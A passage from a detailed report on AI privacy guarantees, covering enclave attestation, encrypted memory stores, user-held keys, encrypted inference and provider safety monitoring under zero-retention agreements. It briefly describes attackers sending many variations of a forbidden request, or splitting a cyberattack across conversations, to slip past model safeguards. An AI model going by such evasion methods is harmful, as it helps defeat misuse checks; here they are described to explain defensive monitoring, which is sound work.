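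The phone cannot observe the deletion. It can only check that the enclave runs a listed version of the software, so someone must examine that version to establish that it stores nothing.

WhatsApp users can turn on a report, off by default, that records what the phone sent, what it received, the attestation and Cloudflare's signature. Researchers can use this report to check a real connection. However, Meta also writes the app that performs all the phone's checks. An update that skipped them would remove the protection without changing the enclaves, so a full examination has to include the app.

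### Apple's five requirements

Apple built Private Cloud Compute, which predates Private Processing, from many of the same parts. Apple set five requirements for it:

1. Stateless computation: the system uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards, even in logs.
2. Enforceable guarantees: the protection is technical and doesn't depend on outside components, such as the machines that distribute traffic.
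3. No privileged runtime access: staff have no way around the protection, even during an outage. Apple left remote login and debugging tools out of the servers altogether.
4. Non-targetability: as in WhatsApp's system, an attacker can't single out one user.
5. Verifiable transparency: researchers can check the guarantees and confirm that the software in use is the software they examined.

Apple uses more than software to meet the first requirement. Each server encrypts its working storage with random keys that it replaces at every restart, so data left there by mistake becomes unreadable.

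Apple uses single-use credentials and an outside relay for non-targetability, much as Meta does. The phone also encrypts each request for only a small group of servers, so an attacker who takes over one server can decrypt only a small portion of all requests. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components at the factory before sealing the server. Its teams check the server again at the data centre while an observer from outside the company watches.

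### How Google's system differs

Google introduced Private AI Compute in November 2025 to run its Gemini models in the cloud for features on people's devices. In *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), Google promises that user data is "not available to anyone other than the user, including Google". Apple makes nearly the same promise, but the two companies provide different evidence for it.

| | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Google's Private AI Compute, as of November 2025 |
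|---|---|---|
| Whose chip signs the attestation? | Apple's, on its own servers; for sensitive components on Google's machines, at least two independent vendors | AMD's for ordinary processors; Google's Titan chip for its AI processors |
| Can outsiders inspect the software? | Yes, Apple publishes every production version and some of the source code | Google publishes fingerprints; auditors it hired have examined selected parts |
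| Does the user's device enforce the check? | Yes, it encrypts requests only for servers running software in the public log | Only indirectly: it checks for a key that Google's systems control |
| Does the system keep the data? | No, it deletes the data after replying | No, it discards the data when the session ends |

The most important difference is that Google's own services, rather than the user's phone, check the attestation. Anderson and colleagues traced the process in Google's system. The phone encrypts its data for a public key that comes with Google's software. An internal Google service called Keystore holds the matching private key and uses it only for a server that presents an authorisation token. Another internal service, Borg Prime, issues the token after verifying the server's attestation. The phone therefore has assurance that Google's systems approved the server, but no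 direct evidence of which software the server is running.

This arrangement is good protection against a dishonest employee. Google manages Keystore, Borg Prime and its AI processors under separate procedures, so that no single insider can subvert any of them enough to extract data. But Anderson and colleagues found that Google could still expose the data if it decided to "as a whole organization", for instance by having Borg Prime authorise a server with altered software. This falls short of the promise that the data is unavailable to Google, at least if "Google" means the company as well as its staff.

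Google's list of fingerprints helps less than Apple's log because the phone doesn't check the server's measurement against the list. A reader of the list therefore can't tell whether the server that handled a particular request was running one of the listed programs. Google acknowledged the possible threat of "undiscoverable modification of the system". It planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence and to make more of its code available, which would narrow the gap with Apple.

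Google's announcement, *Private AI Compute*, presents "one integrated Google tech stack" as an advantage. Such a stack may well make the system easier to secure against outsiders, but it also means that the company being checked designs the AI processor, writes the software and approves the servers.

Apple's original servers have part of the same problem. Anderson and colleagues point out that whoever designs and builds the hardware could add a hidden way to extract data, which publishing the software wouldn't reveal. Meta buys its chips from AMD and Nvidia, so it would need a vendor's help to produce false evidence this way. Meta doesn't try to defend against such collusion, but on this point its design still gives better evidence than one in which the operator makes the chip. Apple requires two vendors for its expansion into Google's data centres, which gives stronger protection because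 one dishonest vendor should not be enough to produce false evidence.

### What is in use in late 2026

Apple, Google and Meta all run enclave systems for the public. Meta's Incognito Chat extended this protection from help with messages to chatbot conversations.

OpenAI's version is at an earlier stage. The company introduced Private Inference on 29 September and began testing it with a small group of business customers on 25 November, according to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026). Prompts and responses are supposed to stay encrypted except inside "attested confidential environments". OpenAI is still adding the computing capacity it needs and has given no date for general release. It labels the product an alpha, or early test version, and hasn't announced a price, according to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

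Private Inference doesn't yet protect people who use ordinary ChatGPT. Shekar, who leads the project at OpenAI, called the test a first step toward "private intelligence for everyone". Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses, has had its own product in this field, Model Vault, since September. Customers considering either should ask whether their own software can check the attestation, and what public record they can check the result against.

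In 2025, Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published a design for running models in enclaves, but that isn't evidence that any Anthropic service uses it. Anthropic's newer Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, announced in September 2026, protect business data differently. According to 凤凰网科技, the data is kept in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's own keys. This restricts who can read stored data, but it doesn't by itself hide a conversation from the operator while the model is processing it.

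Smaller companies may not have to design such a system from scratch. *OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open-source prototype that runs on Intel processors and Nvidia H100 GPUs, both of which are commercially available. It combines attestation of the two chips with an encrypted connection to the user and a verifiable log of the software. (Its name is confusingly close to that of OpenPCC, which Mortensen (2025), in *Introducing OpenPCC*, presented on behalf of the company Confident Security.)

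The researchers tested the prototype with Llama 3 8B, a fairly small language model. For each request, OpenPcc added less than a tenth of the time the GPU needed to run the model once. This figure excludes the overhead of the enclave hardware itself, which the researchers measured separately. It suggests that the checks need not make a service noticeably slower, but a test with a small model can't show how the design would perform with a much larger model and millions of users.

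### What attestation leaves open

An attestation proves which code is running on which hardware, provided that the chip works as intended and its maker has kept the signing keys safe. The code could still be harmful, because the chip will sign the measurement of any program, including one that emails every conversation to the operator.

*Is private inference real yet?*, a review of smaller providers, examined a group of models offered by the provider Redpill in May 2026. The enclaves ran development versions of their software that included a remote login for the operator. The login was part of the measured software, so the attestation was accurate, but a subscriber who saw only that it was valid would not have known that the operator could log in. According to the review, no check on the user's side could close this gap.

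Another provider, Near AI, did better in the review. It publishes every change to its software's configuration on a blockchain, a public record that many computers keep jointly. The review assumed that customers would connect through a program that refuses a changed version until someone has checked and accepted it. Users of this program don't have to notice changes themselves, though they have to rely on whoever checks them.

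Even honest, well-reviewed code can contain mistakes. In WhatsApp's Private Processing system, each enclave serves several users, so a flaw in the service could let an attacker in one session reach messages from another. AMD also says its protection does not cover some indirect attacks, including ones that infer secrets from how a program uses the processor's cache. Meta says it adds other defences and would consider switching the system off if a serious flaw had no fix.

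The imaginary health company could rent servers with standard enclave chips and truthfully advertise "hardware-attested AI". To judge whether this supports the claim that "not even we can see them", a subscriber would need to know whether the phone refuses to send a profile when the check fails, whether anyone independent has read the exact software version the phone accepts, and whether that version lets the company log in. Good answers to all three would only show that the profile is protected while the model is using it. Between sessions, the million profiles are in the memory store, where their secrecy depends on who can obtain the keys.

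## Checking who holds the keys to stored profiles

Apple and Meta can promise that nobody will read today's conversation next year partly because their enclave systems don't keep it. The health assistant has to store a subscriber's allergies for years, and a million long histories won't fit in its enclaves' memory, so the company keeps them encrypted on ordinary cloud disks.

Encrypting stored profiles doesn't keep the company out if its own software holds the key. The key has to stay on the subscriber's device or inside an enclave that releases it to nobody. Even if the key is kept on the device, the device usually has to share it with the enclave for the duration of each request, because the model needs readable text.

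### What the pattern of reads gives away

Suppose the health company has no key but runs the disks. When a subscriber asks about a lump, software in the enclave fetches the stored passages closest in meaning to the question, and the company can see which encrypted blocks it fetches. If one of those blocks was stored on the day a breast clinic sent a letter, the company can guess the subject. It can then tell when the subject comes up again by watching for later reads of the same block.

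The enclave could hide which items it uses by reading the subscriber's whole database for every question. Kaviani and colleagues found that this would take 4.55 GiB of data per question for a database of 524,000 items.

Oblivious RAM, or ORAM, is a more efficient method. The enclave scatters encrypted blocks across a tree-shaped structure on the disk and keeps a private map of where each one is. For every lookup it reads a fixed number of blocks, most of them unneeded, then moves the requested block to a new random place. Two lookups of the same passage therefore look no more alike than lookups of two different passages. The work per lookup grows with the logarithm of the database's size, so doubling the database adds only slightly more reading. With ORAM, the same 524,000 items took 1.71 MiB per question, about 2,700 times less than with the previous method.

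### How Opal stores a personal memory

Opal, the private memory system that Kaviani and colleagues designed, keeps two ORAM databases on the disk. One holds the user's documents and messages, cut into passages of about 50 words. The other holds embeddings, lists of numbers that represent each passage's meaning and allow searching by meaning. Embeddings need the same protection as the text because they reveal nearly as much.

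While a user is active, the enclave keeps a small index of people, dates, sources and projects inside it. If the user asks what a doctor said last Monday, the enclave uses the index to narrow the search before it reads the disk. Every question therefore causes the same number of disk reads. When the user is inactive, the enclave encrypts the index, pads it to a fixed size and saves it outside.

The user's device holds the secret key and sends it to the enclave with each request. Only the user and the enclave can decrypt the data, and the enclave can do so only while it has the key. The device also sends a counter that goes up with every request, and the enclave stops if its copy of the database doesn't match the current count. Without this check, a dishonest host could swap the database for an older copy, such as one from before the user corrected a wrong diagnosis. After a crash, the system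 may lose changes made since its last checkpoint.

Kaviani and colleagues prove how little the host can learn. In their proof, an adversary picks two collections of personal data of equal size and two lists of requests, with questions and additions in the same order. The system runs on one of the two, chosen at random. The adversary watches everything outside the enclave and guesses which one it was:

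Pr[the guess is right] ≤ 1/2 + negl(λ)

The term negl(λ) approaches zero as the keys get longer, so an observer's guess is hardly better than a coin toss. The proof assumes that nobody has broken into the enclave.

The host still learns who is connecting, when, how often, and whether they are asking a question or adding data. The health company could see that a subscriber had started asking ten questions a night, but not what the questions were about.

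Answering a question took 2.32 seconds on average, compared with 1.48 seconds when the same software used unencrypted storage. Adding an item took 0.94 seconds, about twice as long as without protection. For a million users, as many as the health assistant has, Kaviani and colleagues estimate $1.4 million a year for computing and storage, or $5.2 million including the models. Reading the whole database each time would cost about $25 million.

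In a test on a year of invented personal data, with 190,000 emails, messages and other items, Opal found passages containing the answer to 60.5% of the questions. Graphiti, a memory system without Opal's privacy protections, managed 56.9%, so the protections didn't reduce accuracy. But the test database had room for only about one year of data, and items that nobody looks up eventually expire. Opal keeps summaries of older material, but these may omit details such as a drug reaction from four years ago.

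Opal's protection also begins only when data reaches the enclave. Kaviani and colleagues mention an alternative in which the provider prepares incoming data itself, as many existing services do. If hospital records pass through the health company's ordinary servers in readable form before reaching the enclave, the company can copy them there, however well it protects the disk. As of April 2026, an unnamed major AI provider had evaluated Opal and was considering its techniques for a service with millions of users.

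### How MemTrust handles keys

*MemTrust* (Zhou, Ustiugov and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory that several AI tools could share, so that a user wouldn't have to explain the same background to each one. Two of the paper's four authors work at Supermem AI. An enclave extracts facts from the user's documents and conversations, encrypts them and stores them in ordinary databases outside the enclave. When a tool requests information, the enclave decrypts what it needs and checks what that tool may access.

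The design allows the user to hold the master key. Alternatively, an enclave can derive the master key and encrypt it with a key built into the hardware, so that it survives a restart. Then no person holds the master key, so nobody can lose it. But when the company updates the enclave's software, the new version needs the key too. Whoever decides which versions may receive it could approve one that copies the profiles out. A company that uses this arrangement can claim at most that it couldn't read the profiles undetected, and only if it has to publish every approved version.

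MemTrust disguises the pattern of reads but leaves oblivious RAM (ORAM) to future work, so it offers weaker protection than Opal against someone watching the disks. Kaviani and colleagues criticise a related approach, which hides each read in a group of others, because an observer can compare the groups over time and see what recurs.

In a test with 10,000 documents, 50,000 emails and a million stored facts, the protection added less than 20% to the prototype's running cost. Opal took 57% longer to answer questions than it would have without protection. The two tests used different data and hardware, so the difference between their results is only a rough guide to the overhead of hiding the reads.

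The MemTrust prototype used either a small model of its own or Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which it reached over the internet. Text sent to Gemini leaves the enclave, so users of that version also have to trust Google.

### Services whose users hold the key

Confer is a chatbot from Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of the messaging app Signal. New users create a passkey, a sign-in credential that their device protects with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. According to heise online's *Confer*, the device derives further keys from the passkey and keeps them, so the company can't see or use them. Muffett's *Moxie Marlinspike, of Signal fame, announces partnership with Meta* quotes Marlinspike's promise that nobody but the users has access to their conversations, "not even me!" Marlinspike also plans to build Confer's technology into Meta's AI chat, while Confer stays independent.

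Tinfoil, a company that rents out enclaves and runs its own chatbot in them, documents its storage in more detail. Tinfoil says the user's key encrypts chats, uploaded documents, project files and personal settings, including the user's name and traits. The company stores the encrypted text and some metadata needed to sync devices. Tinfoil says an enclave also maintains a search index for each user, encrypted under a key derived from the user's own, so people can search old chats without showing them to the company. The web app doesn't add encryption to copies kept on the user's computer, so anyone who can open the browser's files may be able to read them.

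A web page that handles a key can also leak it. Tinfoil (2025) considered hiding the key from the page's code but decided against it, because users could not then copy the key to a second device. It also thought hiding the key would add little protection, since an attacker who got malicious code into the page would already have enough access to do harm. Tinfoil was discussing outside attackers, but any company that runs a web chat also supplies the page, so a subscriber who holds the key must still trust that company not to supply code that leaks it.

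### Models trained on one customer's data

Some companies offer to train a model on a customer's own data, which puts information about the customer into the model's weights. Workshop Labs does this with Silo, a system that runs in Tinfoil's enclaves. According to Tinfoil (2026), customers send encrypted training data into an enclave, the fine-tuning happens inside, and the resulting weights never leave. Workshop Labs designed Silo so that the company itself can't see the data. This description comes from Tinfoil, which sells the enclaves, so it is evidence of the design but doesn't show that anyone has tested it.

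The weights may have memorized some of the data, so it matters who can copy them and who can log in to use the model. Workshop Labs runs its login system in Tinfoil's enclaves, along with the software for training and serving the models. Attestation therefore covers the program that decides who may use a customer's model, and an outsider who can inspect that program can check whether it lets staff in.

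The claim that the weights never leave probably means they never leave in readable form. An enclave loses its memory when it shuts down, so a model the customer wants to use next month has to be stored outside it, encrypted under a key that somebody or some enclave holds. If the weights never left at all, the customer couldn't take a copy to another provider either.

The health company would get much less from this method if it trained a single model on all one million profiles. Its staff wouldn't see the training text, but subscribers might extract each other's details by asking the model questions, and an employee could sign up as a subscriber and try the same.

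### Computing on data that stays encrypted

All of these systems rely on an enclave to read the text, so users must trust the chip's maker. Fully homomorphic encryption would remove the need for both the enclave and that trust, because the server computes on the data without decrypting it.

In a simplified example, a patient wants a server to add two blood pressure readings, 120 and 130, without the server learning them. The patient adds a secret number to each, 700 to the first and 900 to the second, and sends 820 and 1,030. The server returns the sum, 1,850. The patient subtracts the total of the secret numbers, 1,600, and gets the correct sum, 250.

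This trick works for addition but fails for multiplication. A fully homomorphic scheme supports both, as many times as necessary. If Enc encrypts a number, Dec decrypts it, and ⊕ and ⊗ are the server's operations on encrypted numbers, then:

Dec(Enc(a) ⊕ Enc(b)) = a + b

Dec(Enc(a) ⊗ Enc(b)) = a × b

A language model's calculations are mostly additions and multiplications, which programmers can also use to approximate the rest. Computing on encrypted numbers is slow because they are much larger than ordinary ones, and because each operation adds a little error, which the server has to clear away before it ruins the answer. In 2025, Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* judged the method too immature for running AI models, and NCC Group reached a similar conclusion that year.

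On 30 November 2026 Belfort, a company that grew out of a cryptography group at KU Leuven in Belgium, released a language model that works this way. Bel-0 is based on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and produces two tokens a second, over 20 times the speed of any academic prototype, according to *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026). *Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model uses Llama's original weights, runs on eight Nvidia B200 processors, and works on encrypted data in all 32 layers. The server also chooses the next token under encryption, so it doesn't have to send anything back to the user for decryption halfway through.

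Bel-0 is about 70 times slower than an ordinary chatbot. It also costs roughly 600 times as much to run, according to a *WIRED* figure repeated in *Belfort AI* (2026) on the Belgian news site 4Nieuws. Belfort's *Current limitations* says that Bel-0 serves one user at a time and accepts at most 128 tokens of input, or 513 tokens including the answer. An answer that used all the remaining tokens would take more than three minutes. Each conversation consists of one question and one answer, and the system remembers nothing afterwards. The input limit comes to fewer than 100 words, far too few for a profile like those in CIMemories, which had 147 facts on average. Belfort attributes most of these limits to engineering and expects encrypted language models to run at a larger scale by 2029.

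On its front page, Belfort invites visitors to try a sensitive question, such as one about lab results or family history, but warns them not to submit real sensitive data. The company describes Bel-0 as a research preview for test data and acknowledges limits to what its security covers. 4Nieuws, citing *WIRED*, reports that the public demo uses a single shared key, which Belfort stores on its own server. Belfort could therefore, in principle, decrypt the demo's conversations, which is a more specific reason to heed the warning.

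The encrypted calculation in the demo is apparently genuine, but the operator holds the key that decrypts the answer, so a visitor has only Belfort's word that nobody will use it. De Poorter's announcement says instead that "only the user holds the key to read the answer", which is how the method is supposed to work and how a finished product could work.

### Keeping everything on the user's own machine

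Running the model at home is the simplest way to ensure that an AI company cannot see a user's profile, provided that the profile is also stored there and the software doesn't send data back to the company. But the user then has to make backups and keep other people out of the computer.

In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) examined what LM Studio, Ollama and llama.cpp, popular programs for running models at home, do with a user's text. Using four families of models, they put a random marker in each prompt, ran the model, and searched for the marker in the computer's memory and files.

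After the model had answered, the markers were still in memory, in several copies made by different parts of the software. Clearing memory removed only some of them. Some programs also saved prompts to disk as plain text. Another program running under the same user account, such as a browser extension or a code editor plug-in, might be able to read them. The AI company can take advantage of this only if it can get software onto the machine.

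Sharing a local model with other people creates further risks. Ibrahim and colleagues found a flaw in llama.cpp that let one logged-in user restore another's saved conversation in all 200 trials. They also found that response times could reveal whether the software had recently processed text with the same beginning as a new prompt, even over a real long-distance connection. They reported the flaws to the developers.

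On 4 July 2026 the researchers counted 32,723 Ollama installations that anyone on the internet could reach. Some of the owners may not realise this. A reachable installation hasn't necessarily leaked anything, but it lacks the protection people usually expect from a program on their own computer. Reassuringly, the software didn't crash when it was fed more than 12 million malformed model files and similar inputs over 24 hours.

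### Lost keys and account recovery

What cryptographers call the mud puddle test helps show who holds the keys to stored data. If someone loses every device and forgets every password, and the company can still restore the data, then the company had a way to read it all along. *SoK*, a survey of sign-in and recovery (Blessing, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), likewise says that end-to-end encryption requires the provider to be unable to recover such a user's data.

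The result is informative only if every device that held the key is gone. If a subscriber resets a password on a laptop while a phone still holds the key, the phone can pass the key to the laptop, and the old chats may reappear without the company's help.

OpenAI normally lets people recover an account by email. Its optional high-security setting turns that off and relies on passkeys, security keys and recovery keys that the user has to save, but disabling the setting restores email recovery, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*. The setting restricts who can sign in, which makes it harder for a thief to take over an account, but it doesn't change what OpenAI itself can read. A "recovery key" in an account's settings therefore isn't evidence that the stored chats are encrypted in a way that keeps the company from reading them.

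A Tinfoil user who loses the key backup and every passkey loses the data for good. The Start Fresh option creates a new key but, according to Tinfoil's *Cloud sync*, can't recover anything encrypted with the old one. Signal says its optional message backups also can't be recovered without their recovery key, which never leaves the user's device. This is a serious drawback for a chatbot that holds someone's medical history, and people who are ill or old may be the most likely to lose a key.

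To reduce the risk of permanent loss, Tinfoil recommends a passkey that syncs through a service such as Apple's iCloud Keychain, and a copy of the key in a password manager. Either one helps, but the user then has to trust the company that stores the copy. Tinfoil still can't read the data unless it can get the copy from that company.

Recovery can also depend on several parties. *Kintsugi*, a 2025 FOSDEM talk, presents a protocol for recovering keys without putting all the trust in one provider. In many schemes of this type, any three of five helpers can restore a key together, but two can't. With invented numbers, if each helper independently had a 10% chance of being dishonest, the chance of at least three being dishonest would be about 0.9%. The chance of losing the key because three or more were unavailable would be the same if each independently had a 10% chance of being unavailable.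 These figures don't apply if the operator runs three of the helpers, because it could then restore the key alone.

| What happens when a subscriber has lost every device and password | What the operator can claim about stored profiles |
|---|---|
| An email link or the support desk restores everything | It will not look; it has, or can get, a key |
| The account returns but the old data doesn't | It cannot read them, if no other copy of the key exists |
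| A passkey or key stored with another company restores everything | It cannot read them without that company's help |
| Several helpers together restore everything | It cannot read them unless it controls enough of the helpers |
| An enclave releases the key after checking the subscriber's identity | It depends on who can change the enclave's software and the identity check |

Whichever arrangement the health company chooses, the key has to reach an enclave whenever the assistant uses a profile, so the claims in the table hold only while nobody has broken into that enclave. If the company makes email recovery optional, its front page should say that the promise covers only subscribers who have turned recovery off.

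## Checking what still leaves: logs, alerts and statistics

Even if only an enclave can read a subscriber's profile, it still has to send the subscriber answers. The health company also needs to know when a server has failed, how much computing to pay for, and whether somebody is asking the assistant for help with a crime. The enclave therefore has to send out data for these purposes too, and each output can reveal something to an outsider about what happened inside.

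### Answers, logs, metrics and searches

The enclave encrypts its answers for the subscriber's phone. If the assistant can also take actions, it sends some of the profile to other systems. When it books a scan, for instance, the clinic's booking system receives the subscriber's name and the type of scan. OpenAI tells developers that outside tools connected to its models handle the data they receive under their own retention rules.

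Error logs can disclose text by accident. Programmers often have software record the input that made it fail so they can reproduce the fault, and in a health service that input may be somebody's prescription. Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers can send out only the types of logs and metrics that Apple has specified in advance and audited. A server can report that a step failed with a certain error code, but it has no general-purpose way to write out the text it was processing. Researchers can check this in the software Apple publishes.

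Performance metrics contain no text but can still reveal something about a person. A model usually takes longer to process a long profile than a short one, so response time hints at how much information the assistant holds about a subscriber. Averaging over 10,000 requests hides this well, but if only one subscriber uses the assistant during a given minute at four in the morning, the average for that minute reflects the length of that person's profile.

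Web searches are riskier because they contain text. Meta's system sends short search queries out of the enclave in readable form. OpenAI excludes live web search from the agreement it signs with customers who handle medical records under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. A health company that relies on this agreement therefore can't let its assistant search the live web for today's drug recalls. The agreement can cover searches of stored copies of web pages, but only for customers with a zero-retention arrangement.

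OpenAI also has a category called system data, which includes account details, usage statistics, billing information, support requests and the templates that specify which fields a model fills in. Customers who pay to keep their content in one region don't get the same protection for system data. A template with a field for "date of HIV diagnosis" reveals that subscribers are asked for that date, but not what any of them answered.

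### What zero data retention leaves in place

AI providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic offer some business customers *zero data retention*, a promise not to keep prompts and responses after processing a request. Without it, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, or longer if the law or a safety concern requires it. These logs may contain the prompts and responses, along with the results of automated checks on them. Customers need OpenAI's approval to get zero retention. It has never applied to ordinary ChatGPT accounts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

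The promise also depends on which features a customer uses. Even with OpenAI's zero retention switched on, uploaded files, saved conversations and vector stores (databases that software searches by meaning) can stay until the customer deletes them. The model's encrypted intermediate results may stay on the processor's local storage for up to 24 hours, and the response to a background request stays on disk for about ten minutes. Anthropic also keeps files uploaded through its file service until the customer deletes them, and its zero retention doesn't cover beta products unless the two sides have agreed otherwise.

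An assistant with a long memory is the kind of service that would use these features. If the health company kept its million profiles in an OpenAI vector store, it could truthfully advertise a zero-retention agreement while OpenAI stored every profile. A subscriber should ask whether the agreement covers the part of the service that stores profiles.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

In 2026 both providers decided that checking each request separately and retaining nothing was no longer safe enough. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about the weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Each conversation looks like ordinary research, but together they may reveal preparations for a cyberattack.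 Attackers also send hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden request, hoping one will work, and a monitor can detect this only if it retains information about the earlier attempts.

Anthropic responded by ending zero retention for its most capable models. From 9 June 2026, business customers that had used Claude without retention had to accept 30 days of it to use these models. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read the retained conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled route, for example when an automated system has flagged a conversation. Anthropic records every access in a log that the reviewers can't alter. After 30 days it deletes the conversations, except those that its systems have flagged or that the law requires it to keep.

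This is mostly a promise that the operator will not look. The log could make it harder to look undetected, but only if someone outside Anthropic reads it. Anthropic offers eligible organisations encryption keys that they manage themselves and their own record of access. Customers without these have to trust what Anthropic says about its own reviewers.

Anthropic expected to lose business over the rule. In a risk report that Axios quotes, the company called the rule "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" but essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests. Nothing changed for consumer accounts, because Anthropic already retained their conversations.

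### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On 19 August 2026 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that would look for patterns across requests while keeping zero retention. The text stays in storage that the customer controls. Automated software reads it there or fetches it, and OpenAI receives a short safety alert that leaves out the text. OpenAI says its staff see only the alert's category and severity. The customer gets the full alert and can investigate using its own records. To appeal against a decision, the customer can choose to send OpenAI the relevant text.

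OpenAI began a phased release on 22 September. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by a consulting firm, summarises OpenAI's instructions to customers. When an automated check refers a conversation for further analysis, the system encrypts the prompt and response and keeps them in the customer's cloud storage for 30 days. The customer mustn't set its storage to delete them sooner. The system also selects some conversations by sampling, so a stored record doesn't mean that anyone did anything suspicious. OpenAI keeps an index of the records but no copies. If the customer has turned on its own encryption keys, OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt a record.

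Several exceptions apply:

- **Images.** OpenAI's exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material still applies, whatever the customer's settings.
- **Private Retention.** OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for a particular model, with written notice. It then keeps the content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and no human reviews it unless the law requires that.
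- **Safety Retention.** If OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can instead keep conversations that its automated checks have flagged and have people read them.

A customer could therefore sign up for a service whose operator says it can't read flagged text, and later receive a letter moving the customer to a service where the operator's staff do read it. The letter is a safeguard for the customer, but the customer's own users may never hear of the change.

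OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September. Its documentation now refers customers to Appendix A of that paper for details of Private Retention, so the paper has evidently appeared. The appendix matters because OpenAI promised in August that customers would control the encryption keys for the text it stores itself, whereas its documentation describes these logs only as encrypted. Customers should find out who controls the keys for their own account, since OpenAI could read logs encrypted under its own keys.

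### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

In September Anthropic announced a similar design. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* attributes the design to talks with more than 100 customers, including large banks that may not let outsiders see certain records. Automated systems analyse a moving window of recent traffic for stolen passwords and signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. They send their findings directly to the customer. Until the system was ready, eligible customers had zero retention restored for the Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 models.

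The public beta followed in November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the monitor writes up each suspected threat as a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud providers can't review the conversations, and the companies keep no copy once the text has reached the customer's storage. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service or a deployment managed by Google, the cloud provider runs the monitoring and the data stays within that provider's systems.

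Storage in the customer's own account, the customer's own encryption keys and fully automated review are separate options that customers have to choose, so a company that says it uses Enterprise Frontier Safeguards may not have all three.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, all options on | Private Safety Processing with zero retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the text? | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | In the customer's cloud account | In the customer's cloud account |
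| Whose keys protect it? | The provider's, unless the customer adds its own | The customer's | The customer's as well as OpenAI's, if the customer turns this on |
| What reads it? | Automated systems, and approved staff in some cases | Automated systems | Automated systems |
| What signal comes back? | A flag that can lead staff to the text | A Safety Case without the text, for the customer | Category and severity for OpenAI, the full alert for the customer |
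| Who investigates? | Anthropic's reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |
| What are the exceptions? | Flagged or legally required text stays longer | Each protection is optional | Flagged images; OpenAI can withdraw zero retention |

OpenAI points out that the law on reporting child abuse images applies to other AI providers too. Anthropic doesn't mention an exception for these images in its announcement, but a customer should expect one.

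In both designs, customer-held keys prevent the provider's engineers from opening stored records at will, but the customer must still let the provider's monitor decrypt them. Protection during decryption depends on where the monitor runs and who can change it. Neither company's announcement mentions attestation of the monitor. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), considers OpenAI's design entirely feasible and sees verification as the hard part. That seems right for both systems. They are strong evidence that a provider's staff have no routine access, but much weaker evidence that the provider could not gain access if it tried.

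### When the customer is the health company

These designs protect business customers from their AI provider. If the imaginary health company builds its assistant on Claude or an OpenAI model, the protected customer is the health company, the same operator that promised its subscribers "not even we can see them".

Under either design, the health company's cloud account could hold up to 30 days of conversations, encrypted with keys it controls. The company's staff are supposed to investigate any alerts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* tells security managers that they are now responsible for staffing the alert queue. Somebody will usually have to open the conversation to decide whether an alert is a false alarm.

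This is a good result for a bank whose employees use Claude at work, since the bank was always entitled to read its own business records. But it could leave the health assistant's subscribers with less privacy than before. A company that had been sending conversations to a zero-retention model and keeping none itself would now hold readable copies and have a reason to look at them. It could still accurately say "our AI provider can't see your data", but its promise about its own access would be false.

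### How much one alert can reveal

Suppose that the health company instead runs a monitor inside its own enclave, and that the monitor sends out only a category and a severity. With 12 categories and 4 levels of severity, there are 48 possible alerts. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. On average, one alert can carry at most:

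log₂(12 × 4) = log₂(48) ≈ 5.6 bits

Claude Shannon estimated that English carries roughly one bit per letter, so a 500-word conversation carries about 2,500 bits. The alert therefore leaves out more than 99% of the information. But the number of bits measures how many possibilities a message can distinguish, and a short message can still be very sensitive, such as "Self-harm, severity 4", which is one of the 48 possible alerts.

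The alert must also identify an account, or the company couldn't act on it. The account number supplies the roughly 20 bits (log₂ 1,000,000) needed to pick out one subscriber from a million. An employee who reads the alert therefore learns something intimate about a particular person without seeing any of the conversation.

Or the employee may believe something false. Suppose one subscriber in 1,000 discusses suicidal thoughts in a given month, and the monitor flags 90% of them, along with 0.5% of everyone else. Among a million subscribers, it would correctly flag 900 and wrongly flag 4,995:

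900 / (900 + 4,995) ≈ 15%

An alert raises the chance that a particular subscriber has discussed suicide from 0.1% to about 15%, so it reveals a good deal about that person. Yet about 85% of the people flagged would be flagged by mistake, perhaps because they were writing a novel or worrying about a friend. The company couldn't clear them by reading their conversations, because it has promised that it has no way to read them.

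Business customers of OpenAI and Anthropic face a smaller risk of this kind. An alert about a bank with 10,000 employees doesn't by itself identify any one of them, but an alert about a doctor who practises alone points much more clearly to a person.

Ten alerts could carry up to 56 bits, and their timing adds more. The 5.6-bit limit applies equally to categories such as "cyberattack" and "pregnant", so a subscriber can't judge an alert by its size limit alone. The subscriber also needs to know what the categories are, who can change them, and whether a change would appear in a public record.

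### Statistics that an AI writes about users

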